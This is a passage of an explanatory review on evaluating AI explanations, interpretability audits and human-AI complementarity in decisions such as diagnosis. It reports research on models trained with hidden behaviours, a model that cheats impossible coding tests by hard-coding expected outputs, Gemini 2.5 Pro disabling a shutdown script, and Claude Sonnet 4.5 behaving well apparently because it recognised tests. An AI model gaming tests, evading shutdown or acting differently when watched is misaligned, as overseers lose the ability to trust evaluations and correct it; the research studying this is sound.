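Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. In one test, a language model read a tool's output and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. In another, a judge who knew the behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these tests but still failed to help the investigator, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. This gap resembles the one between an explanation's independent value and its behavioural value. The second test probably makes the gap look larger than it is, because evidence seems more obvious to a judge who knows the answer.

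They attribute the gap partly to investigators often not using the tool. In two thirds of the attempts that offered text completion, the investigator never tried it. With prefilling, the investigator often supplied opening words that the model would have written anyway. The framework of Guo and colleagues takes the signal as given, so it doesn't account for the loss when someone could look at useful evidence and doesn't.

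Some tools distracted the investigators. Those that read the Petri summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. This helped them catch models that defer to users' mistakes, which they did in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for chat alone. But it made them worse at catching models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, which they did in only 37, compared with 60. Steering towards honesty was worse, because it made models confess to faults they didn't have, though an ideal agent would have discounted those confessions.

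Investigators also failed to infer the right hypothesis from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Investigators also misread evidence in plain English. When summaries of another model described its growing enthusiasm over a conversation, they mistook this for flattery.

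Haiku 4.5 is a small, old model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as investigators improve. The hidden behaviours are also artificial, because the researchers added them with narrow extra training, which can leave unusually clear traces inside a model.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted, starting from real conversations in which a model did something unexpected. In one, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). It usually said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the function returns 2 to 11. An AI investigator suspected that the names "max" and "min" had misled the model and renamed them "a" and "b". The error then appeared in 1 of 30 answers, down from 26 of 30.

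Thousands of such experiments supply questions with known answers. A predictor reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then gives the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The questions exclude borderline edits, which changed the frequency by more than 15 but less than 50 points. In the terms of a decision problem, the state is whether the edit changes the frequency by at least 30 points, and the conversation is the signal the predictor has before any explanation.

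Some predictors could also consult one of three tools up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about another model's internal activity; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes that activity in prose; and a sparse autoencoder. The table covers 1,294 edits to Gemma's conversations and gives the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen edit that matters above a randomly chosen edit that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

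| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers also varied how often Opus could consult a tool and how many points in the conversation each consultation covered. Across all these settings, the tools changed Opus's score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. The researchers also used another AI model overnight to try to improve the instructions for each tool, without success. This null result is more informative than most because the test was large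 and the researchers tried hard to make the tools work.

The tools did affect the predictor's answers. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's answer on 16 percent of the edits that mattered and 10 percent of those that didn't, usually towards "no effect". Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that mattered and rose from 74 to 81 percent on the others. Whether such a tool raises or lowers overall accuracy therefore depends on the share of edits that matter. If Opus answered in the same way, its overall accuracy would rise from 73.8 to 77.4 percent if a fifth of the edits mattered, but fall from 73.2 to 66.6 percent if four fifths did. The measure in the table doesn't depend on this share.

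Karvonen and colleagues found a likely reason for the failure in the tools' descriptions. These usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 edits that mattered. Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47 percent of the edits that mattered and 30 percent of those that didn't. But adding the clues to the predictions Opus made from the conversation alone improved them by only 0.001. Nearly all the information in the clues was already in those predictions, so the clues had almost no complementary value.

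The tools may also have had little room to improve on the score of 0.81, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. Nobody knows the highest possible score. After the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, it predicted roughly as well as Opus. A different model trained on claims about Qwen did just as well as Qwen. As with the simulated users, these results show only that the highest possible score is at least this high, and they give no sign that it is much higher than what Opus achieved.

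The predictor could read the model's internals but not alter them, because altering them would come close to running the experiment. Methods that do alter them, such as steering, might do better in practice. The researchers also point out that anyone who can query the model can simply try the edit. They intend the test as a stand-in for harder questions that no simple edit would settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested.

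They contrast their result with audits of specially trained models, in which they say the same kinds of tools clearly helped. AuditBench supports this only for some groups of models, but their explanation for the contrast is plausible. A planted behaviour often shows up inside a model as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can look for anything out of place. In the code example, the cause was in the prompt, and the difficulty was knowing which of its many details mattered.

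A common defence of interpretability tools is that they are useful for suggesting hypotheses even if they can't confirm them. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. Investigators in AuditBench struggled to form the right hypothesis, but they had to discover the behaviour themselves, whereas the Claude models were given a description of it and only had to guess the cause. The defence is therefore stronger for tools that search for unknown faults than for tools that explain a known one.

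### Usefulness, understanding and the choice of task

Both studies judge a tool by what someone can do with it, which interpretability researchers have not always done. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his co-workers argued for this approach in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. It would measure progress with "proxy tasks", objective tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal. Examples include finding the hidden goal of a specially trained model and predicting which prompt changes will stop an unwanted behaviour. These are close to the tasks in the two studies.

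The team's best argument for practical tests is its own experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged them largely by how accurately they could reproduce a network's activity using few features. The numbers improved, but nobody could say what a lower error was good for. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built from these features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false.

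The team also recommends trying the simplest method first. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. When they specified in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to look inside the network.

In the 2026 position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues make a similar case. They call research actionable if it guides decisions towards a goal outside interpretability, and they grade it on how precisely it describes the action and how well it tests the result. They want researchers to compare interpretability methods with ordinary alternatives, such as better prompts, as well as with each other. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8 percent of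 the submissions drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

Hullman agrees with the aim but thinks both proposals leave the "concrete task" too vague. Detecting whether a model had toxic training could mean many things, depending on what the auditor sees, how the evaluator scores the auditor and how common such training is. Without these details, a poor result could mean either that the tool failed or that the task left little room for improvement. She recommends defining the task as a decision problem, as Guo and colleagues do.

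AuditBench supports her point, since stating its base rates and scoring is enough to show that blind guessing from the list would beat every tool. But stating a task formally doesn't guarantee a good test. In the toxicity audit, the auditor never received the base rate or the scoring rule. Her remedy is also a worse fit for proxy tasks in which no one has to interpret an explanation. If a researcher alters a model's internals to stop it from lying, for example, the main question is whether the lying stopped. The pragmatists' warnings are more useful for such tasks. They note that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would pass a careless test and miss real deception.

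Another objection is that it is too early to ask for usefulness. Orgad and colleagues cite David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, who defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. In the discussion below *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the practical effects of their theories before they had them. Others reply that most progress comes from modest steps, and that curiosity also drove much of the AI research that created the present risks.

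Decision theory partly supports studying a model's internals out of curiosity. By Blackwell's theorem, a signal that contains all the information in another signal is at least as useful for every decision, including decisions no one has thought of yet. A real advance in understanding could therefore be valuable even if it fails today's tests. But researchers can't use the theorem to determine whether they have made such an advance, and an explanation can feel illuminating without containing anything new, so they still need some test, even if it only checks a surprising prediction.

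The pragmatists largely accept this. They want some of the field to follow its curiosity, but disagree about how much. They advise exploring for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then either finding a task that confirms the insight or moving on. Yet their own leading example began without a task. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in some safety tests, apparently because it could tell that they were tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic was curious what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. When they steered it towards thinking so, it misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. In another project, on the character that a chatbot adopts, researchers working with Lindsey explored for a month or two before they found anything they could measure. A strict two-week limit might have ended that project too soon, although the pragmatists allow one extension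 and accept that a team with early access to new models can explore for longer.

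## Reading the gaps and deciding whether to deploy

Once a trial is over, the evaluator can compare its result with the two values she calculated beforehand. Guo and colleagues recommend working down from the theoretic value to the human-complementary value and then to the behavioural value, since a problem at one level often explains a disappointing figure at the next. Five patterns are worth knowing:

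| Pattern | Likely cause | Check | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low theoretic value | The case information is little help with this decision | Recalculate the ceiling with a better model and with people's decisions added | Collect new information or choose another task |
| High theoretic value, low human-complementary value | People already use most of the information | Compare people's own score with R(A^H), the score of an ideal agent who sees their decisions | Give feedback if their own score is much lower; otherwise try less experienced users or drop the explanation |
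| High human-complementary value, low behavioural value | The explanation lacks what people miss, or they don't use it | Calculate what the explanation itself adds to their decisions, R(A^H, Z) − R(A^H) | Change the explanation if this is small; improve the display or train people if it is large |
| Negative behavioural value | The explanation makes wrong advice persuasive, or distracts people from better evidence | Compare the effect on cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong | Withhold the explanation until a new version does better |
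| Behavioural value above the theoretic value | Without the explanation, people scored below the prior-only score | Compare their starting score with R(∅) | Tell everyone the base rate and the scoring rule, then repeat the trial |

The behavioural value may also be low only because the trial was too small, so she should check its margin of error before looking for a cause.

The check in the third row measures only the information in the explanation itself, but an explanation can also help by prompting people to look again at something in the case. A small figure is therefore weak evidence against the explanation. A large figure is more informative because it means people had the missing information in front of them and didn't use it.

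Guo and colleagues regard the last pattern as a sign of poor task design, because telling people the base rate could have produced part of the gain. In the earlier example, where doctors went from 50 to 75 percent, knowing the base rate could have accounted for 7.5 of the 25 points.

### The share of the available improvement

To judge the size of a gain, the evaluator can divide it by the improvement that was still available:

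share captured = (score with the explanation − score without it) / (ceiling − score without it)

Suppose the doctors in the two-feature example can see the prediction of a model that makes the best use of both features, but they ignore it and go by the test result. They are right for 72.5 percent of patients and could be right for at most 77.5 percent. In a trial, an explanation that points out when the symptom is absent raises their accuracy to 74 percent. The explanation achieves (0.740 − 0.725) / (0.775 − 0.725) = 30 percent of the available improvement.

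The doctors disagree with the model only about the quarter of patients who have a positive test and no symptom. The model is right for 60 percent of these patients, and the explanation leads the doctors to switch to the model's answer for 30 percent of them.

So the explanation helps, but the team is still 3.5 points less accurate than the model alone, which is right for 77.5 percent of patients. The team can at best match the model, because the doctors have no information that the model lacks.

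The share doesn't depend on where the scoring scale starts, but it becomes unstable when people are already close to the ceiling. If the gain of 0.015 has an interval from −0.005 to 0.035, the share could be anywhere from −10 to 70 percent, even if the other figures are exact. The calculated share is also a maximum if the estimated ceiling is only a minimum.

The denominator is also larger than the human-complementary value when people misinterpret information they already have. For the overconfident doctors in the earlier example, an explanation that only made them less confident could achieve 61 percent of the available improvement without giving them any new information about a patient.

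### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

People who see an AI's advice may fall short of the ceiling because they follow it too often or too rarely, or on the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these losses. It treats the decision as a choice between the person's own answer and the AI's, and defines the reliance level as how often the person chooses the AI's answer when the two differ.

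Suppose physicians and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question about each of 100 patients, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right for 80 percent of the 50 patients with clear scans and 30 percent of the 50 with blurred scans. The physicians follow the AI for 45 of the patients with clear scans and 25 of those with blurred scans.

| Policy | Times the AI is followed | Expected right answers |
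|---|---|---|
| Always keep the physician's answer | 0 | 45 |
| Always follow the AI | 100 | 55 |
| Best possible choice | 50 | 75 |
| Best possible choice at the physicians' reliance level | 70 | 67 |
| What the physicians did | 70 | 62 |

The best possible choice beats the better fixed policy by 75 − 55 = 20 answers. The physicians lost (75 − 67) / 20 = 40 percent of this gain by following the AI at the wrong overall rate (the reliance loss) and (67 − 62) / 20 = 25 percent by following it on the wrong cases (the discrimination loss). They achieved the remaining 35 percent.

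Researchers more often define appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues argue that this definition leads to contradictions. A team that does better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone seems to rely on the AI too little, yet researchers who apply the usual definition to such teams often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice. In the two-feature example, doctors who always followed the model would accept wrong advice for 10 percent of patients. The usual definition would misleadingly count this as over-reliance, although nobody with the same information could do better.

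In that example, the whole remaining loss of 3.5 points is reliance loss. The patients on whom the doctors and the model disagree all have the same two features, so there are no better or worse cases to pick. The doctors simply need to follow the model more often. (The loss has to stay in points here, because the best possible choice is no better than the model alone and the formula would divide by zero.)

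Each gap likely needs a different remedy. People who rely on an AI too little may not know how accurate it is, and it is easy to tell them its accuracy on new cases. People who can't tell good advice from bad may need a better explanation, or a display that makes them think about the case before they accept an answer. Someone may also judge the AI's accuracy correctly and still follow its advice too often or too rarely, because she misunderstands how serious each mistake is or because the researchers made assumptions about this that she doesn't share.

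To use this method, the evaluator needs a record of each person's answer from before they saw the advice. The method also gives no special credit when discussion leads the person to an answer that neither they nor the AI started with.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also go wrong when the AI agrees with them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Saurabh Amin and his co-workers, gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1 percent of patients. A physician and an AI each flag 70 percent of the patients who have it and 1 percent of those who don't. After a single flag, the chance of disease is 6.5 percent. After two flags it is 83 percent, but only if the physician and the AI make their mistakes independently. If both always react to the same shadow on the same scan, the chance is still 6.5 percent after the second flag.

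Economists call the mistake of treating shared evidence as independent "correlation neglect". *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* includes a mathematical model of people who make this mistake. In this model, the effect of the AI's advice on their average error is the value of its new information minus a penalty for using it badly. Both depend on the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

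Say a physician is estimating a quantity from nine equally good pieces of evidence, and what she knows about patients in general is worth one more piece. She already has three quarters of the evidence that the AI uses. The model then gives these average squared errors:

| Pieces of evidence the AI has | Physician alone | AI alone | Physician with AI, counting shared evidence twice | Ideal use of both | Best choice for this physician |
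|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (3 shared) | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.102 | 0.091 | Withhold the AI |
| 8 (6 shared) | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.093 | 0.083 | Assist |
| 12 (9 shared) | 0.100 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.077 | Automate |

In the first row, the AI has one piece of evidence that the physician lacks, and an ideal agent would benefit from it. But the physician gives too much weight to the three pieces they share, and her estimates get slightly worse.

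With low overlap, the advice helps even when the AI is weak, so a hospital should never withhold it. With very high overlap, assistance is never the best choice, so the hospital should go straight from physicians alone to the AI alone once the AI is good enough. In every case, the AI alone eventually becomes the best choice if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

This theoretical result assumes that people never learn and that the overlap stays the same as AI improves. The second assumption is reasonable if each new system draws more evidence from the same pool, but a new sensor or a change in what physicians look at would alter the overlap.

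An evaluator can look for correlation neglect by asking people how confident they are before and after they see the AI's advice. If they become 95 percent confident whenever the AI agrees with them but are right in only 80 percent of those cases, they may be counting the same evidence twice. An explanation that lists what the AI used could then help them see which evidence they had already considered. But it could also backfire if, for example, a physician treats a heatmap over a shadow they had already noticed as a second opinion.

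### When the AI is much better than the people

Many attempts at human-AI teamwork now pair ordinary people with a far more accurate model. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, studied this situation with 1,886 questions from nine sources, on tasks that included reading long documents, checking facts, answering graduate-level science questions and spotting deception. More than 420 people recruited online answered the questions, as did GPT-5-mini, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken.

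The researchers left out one set of 300 questions when they combined the answers, because the AI got 98 percent of them right. They used part of the remainder to set their rules and tested the rules on the other 952 questions. The AI was right on 68.9 percent of these, and a majority vote of the people was right on 49.9 percent. The best rule, which passed a question to people when the AI seemed unsure, was right on 69.3 percent. The gain of 0.4 points is about four questions, far too few to distinguish from chance.

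People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, which limited the possible gain. Even a perfect choice between their answers would have scored about 78 percent. The rule achieved about a twentieth of that possible gain because it relied on confidence, and the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

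Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions where the AI was least confident, by showing them its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy on 122 test questions rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the AI's own 37.7 percent. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on the questions the AI had answered correctly, but the 5.3-point rise on the others was not statistically significant. Weighted by how often the AI was right, about two thirds of the overall gain came from questions it had answered correctly. People also tended to choose the AI's first answer, even when the second was right.

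No group saw the two answers without explanations, so the study doesn't measure the effect of the explanations themselves. The suggestions tended to help when they gave people something easy to check, such as a specific claim to look for in a long text, but on tedious questions people used them to avoid checking.

In another kind of help, the AI split each question into smaller ones and gave people the ones it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, lowered it by 42 points on the science questions, and made no difference on the deception tasks. When the AI split up a suspicious conversation about gardening, it asked people about gardening, and nobody had to decide whether the other party was being deceptive.

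The participants were not experts, and specialists might have corrected more of the AI's mistakes. Even so, the participants did slightly better than the AI on one of the deception tasks, where they noticed attempts at manipulation while the AI detected technical threats. That suggests using the type of case, instead of the AI's confidence, to decide which cases people review.

### Formal conditions for beating both

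Several papers from 2026 set out conditions under which a team can achieve complementarity, but they don't all define it the same way. The main difference is whether the team has to beat the better of the human and the AI over a whole dataset, or the better of their two answers on each case.

Campagner and colleagues use the whole dataset. Their most general condition also covers teams that sometimes reject an answer on which the person and the AI agree. In one of their clinical studies, 12 radiologists read knee scans with an AI's help. They kept a right answer when the AI was wrong in 202 readings, and kept a wrong answer when the AI was right in 238. When the AI agreed with them, they abandoned 11 right answers and corrected one wrong answer. Out of 1,548 readings, the team therefore got 46 fewer right than the AI alone (202 − 238 − 11 + 1 = −46).

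By the same sum, the team in a study of bowel lesions gave 954 − 251 − 173 + 245 = 775 more right answers than the AI alone, out of 10,580. By a similar sum, the team gave 359 more right answers than the endoscopists working alone. Teams achieved complementarity in three of the seven studies.

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argues for the stricter standard, at least where a mistake on a single case can be serious. This standard takes the better of the person's and the AI's answers on each case and uses the average error of those answers as the benchmark. Suppose the person's errors on two cases are 0 and 4, the AI's are 4 and 0, and the team's are 1 and 1. The team has complementarity over the dataset because its average error is 1, while the person and the AI each average 2 alone. But it falls short of the stricter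 benchmark, which is 0 because one of them had a perfect answer on each case.

Under this standard, a team that only chooses between the person's answer and the AI's can't achieve complementarity, even if it always chooses correctly. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the team can gain only by rejecting an answer on which both agree. None of the seven clinical studies meets the standard. In the study of bowel lesions, the doctors corrected 245 shared mistakes but gave a wrong final answer in 964 cases where the doctor, the AI or both had been right.

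*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* again looks at average results, but compares the team only with the human alone. It asks when someone who is unsure how good the AI is can still be certain of benefiting from it. If she knew exactly how the AI's predictions related to the truth, any new information in them would help. If she knows only that they are at least somewhat informative, she can guarantee an improvement when the AI's errors are unrelated to hers or tend to go the opposite way. If the errors tend to go the same way, she needs

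γ < δ × (share of the variation in her own estimates that is error),

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth. (Covariance measures how far two quantities move together.) If δ is 0.5 and a fifth of the variation in an expert's estimates is error, γ has to be below 0.1. For a less reliable person, with half of the variation coming from error, the limit is 0.25. So when the two make similar mistakes, the people who can safely use the AI are mainly those who are bad at the task. The errors of GPT-5 models had a correlation of 0.96 with people's on one set of forecasting questions, and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiments.

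| Work | Level at which it compares errors | What the team has to beat | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campagner and colleagues | Whole dataset | Human alone and AI alone | People and the AI correct more of each other's mistakes than they introduce |
| *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* | Average over all cases | Human alone and AI alone | The AI adds enough new evidence to outweigh double counting, but isn't yet better than the team |
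| *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* | Average over all cases, for every plausible quality of AI | Human alone | The AI is informative and its errors don't follow the person's too closely |
| Ferrario | Each case, then averaged | The better answer on each case | The team produces answers better than either one it started with |

A hospital choosing a system should compare averages over the whole dataset, because its options are physicians alone, the AI alone or the two together. It can't choose the better answer on each case, since nobody knows which one that is until the outcome is known. When outcomes are uncertain, the stricter standard, which compares the team with the better answer on each case, also penalizes the team for not being lucky, as does the count of mistakes in the complementarity potential described earlier. This standard is more useful for reviewing decisions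 afterwards, to find cases where the physician or the AI had the right answer but the team's final decision was wrong.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that averages can hide harm to a particular group of patients. The evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison for each group that matters. Ferrario and colleagues add that complementarity is only relative. A poor AI and an untrained user can achieve it by doing slightly less badly together than either does alone, but no user can achieve it with a perfect AI because there is nothing left to improve.

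### Choosing what to deploy

The evaluator now has to make a recommendation. In the two-feature example, the hospital can expect 725 correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients if doctors see the prediction, 740 if they also see the explanation, and 775 if the model decides alone. She could also recommend trying to improve the explanation or the way doctors use it, or letting the model make only some of the decisions.

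**Redesign** makes sense when people are missing something that the explanation doesn't show. Guo and colleagues suggest running a pilot without explanations, then choosing the explanation that adds the most to the decisions people made. The best choice may be as simple as a statement of how often the AI is right, which contains nothing about the individual patient but which people can use to decide when to trust their own knowledge instead. Campagner and colleagues want explanations to show how reliable the advice is for the case at hand, or to offer alternatives. The results from Xu and colleagues are a reason to test offering alternatives before adopting it.

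**Training** is the better choice when the explanation contains what people need and they still choose badly. The training should address the type of loss found. The doctors in the example need to learn that the model is right in 60 percent of the cases where they disagree with it. The physicians with blurred scans need to practice recognizing when the AI is likely to be wrong, and to see the correct answer after each case.

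**Routing** means giving some cases to the AI and others to people. It can beat every other option if each side is better on cases that someone can identify in advance. The evaluator should find the routing rule on one set of cases and test it on another, and shouldn't assume the AI's confidence will be a good enough guide. Confidence separated easy beer reviews from hard ones, but failed on the deception tasks.

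**Automation** is worth considering when the AI alone scores higher than the team and people's decisions add nothing to its predictions, so that R(A^H, Ŷ) − R(Ŷ) is close to zero. Both are true in the two-feature example, where automation would give 35 more correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients than the team with the explanation. A real hospital would want stronger evidence, because its doctors may notice things that were rare or absent in the test data. Someone also has to remain responsible for the patient. If people's decisions do add information, full automation loses it, and routing or training may recover it.

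The hospital should withhold the explanation when it lowers people's scores, or when it has no measurable benefit and takes time to read. The hospital can still show the prediction. If the prediction itself makes people's decisions worse, as it does for the physician who has the weak AI and counts evidence twice, the hospital should withhold both.

### What the explanation costs

Ferrario and colleagues observe that research on complementarity usually ignores the time and effort needed to achieve it. If the doctors take 20 seconds to read each explanation, they spend 5.6 hours on 1,000 patients to get 15 more diagnoses right, or about 22 minutes for each one. Whether that time is well spent depends on how dangerous a missed disease is and whether the next test would catch it anyway.

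The hospital could cut reading time by having doctors answer first and showing the explanation only if they disagree with the model. In this example, doctors would then read explanations for only those 250 patients, who account for all the benefit. Reading would take 83 minutes, or under six minutes for each additional right diagnosis. Answering first takes time too, and people may defend an answer they have already given, so this version needs its own trial.

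Some burdens arise outside the decision itself. Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic examiner who compares voices on recordings using a speaker-recognition tool. The examiner and the tool usually agree, and working through the case together adds little accuracy. But the examiner has to document every extra step and defend it in court, and the delay holds up other investigations. Ferrario and colleagues argue that the laboratory shouldn't pursue complementarity here and should focus on keeping its already reliable process. They use the example as an illustration and did not measure these burdens. They propose that institutions set a threshold for how much a gain must be worth after subtracting such burdens.

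### When the law requires an explanation

A legal duty to explain, such as a lender's duty to tell rejected applicants its main reasons, applies whatever a trial finds. The test for such an explanation is whether it gives the true reasons in a form the applicant can understand.

The lender may still be able to choose who sees the explanation and when under this duty. Reasons that an applicant is entitled to receive afterwards don't have to be on the loan officer's screen while she decides. If they make her more likely to accept the model's mistakes, the lender could show them to her only after she has recorded her own view. A rule that requires users to be able to review a model's logic is more restrictive, but may allow an explanation that opens on request. The evaluator should find out exactly what the rule requires and compare the versions that comply. The arm without an explanation is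 still useful in an experiment on past cases, because it shows how much complying improves or worsens decisions.

Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators against legally requiring complementarity. Developers would then aim to do slightly better than either the person or the AI alone, which is little evidence that the whole process is reliable.

### When to test again

All three values describe a particular set of cases, and two of them also describe particular people. A change in any of the parts makes some of the old results unreliable:

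| What changed | Theoretic value | Human-complementary value | Behavioural value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | Still valid | Still valid, but recalculate the part the explanation supplies | Run a new trial |
| The model, with the same case information | Still valid | Collect new decisions with the new predictions | Run a new trial |
| The users, or their experience | Still valid unless they have different private information | Collect new decisions | Run a new trial |
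| The mix of cases | Recalculate | Collect new decisions | Run a new trial |
| The costs of each mistake | Recalculate | Recalculate, with new decisions if people would act differently | The same |

A better model isn't always a safe replacement. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* cites a 2019 study by Gagan Bansal and his colleagues, which showed that an update can make an AI more accurate but the team using it less accurate, because people come to rely on the AI too much. An update can also change which option is best. In the table of shared evidence, the hospital should withhold the weakest AI, use the next one as an assistant and let the strongest decide alone, even though the physician is the same in each case.

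People change as well. Doctors who have learned from an explanation to look for the symptom may no longer need the explanation, so its behavioural value will fall for a good reason. Others may stop reading it after a few weeks. Ferrario and colleagues recommend continued monitoring, records of every update and agreed triggers for a new evaluation. They note that the EU's AI Act has a similar emphasis for high-risk systems.

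Deployers can keep the behavioural value up to date by leaving out the explanation for a small random share of cases, where the law allows it. If a hospital does this for 5 percent of 20,000 patients and later learns the outcomes, it can compare 1,000 decisions made without the explanation with 19,000 made with it. At an accuracy of about 74 percent, the difference would have a margin of error of about 2.8 points. The hospital could then detect whether the explanation has started to do serious harm, but confirming a gain of 1.5 points, like the one in the two-feature trial, would take several times as many patients.
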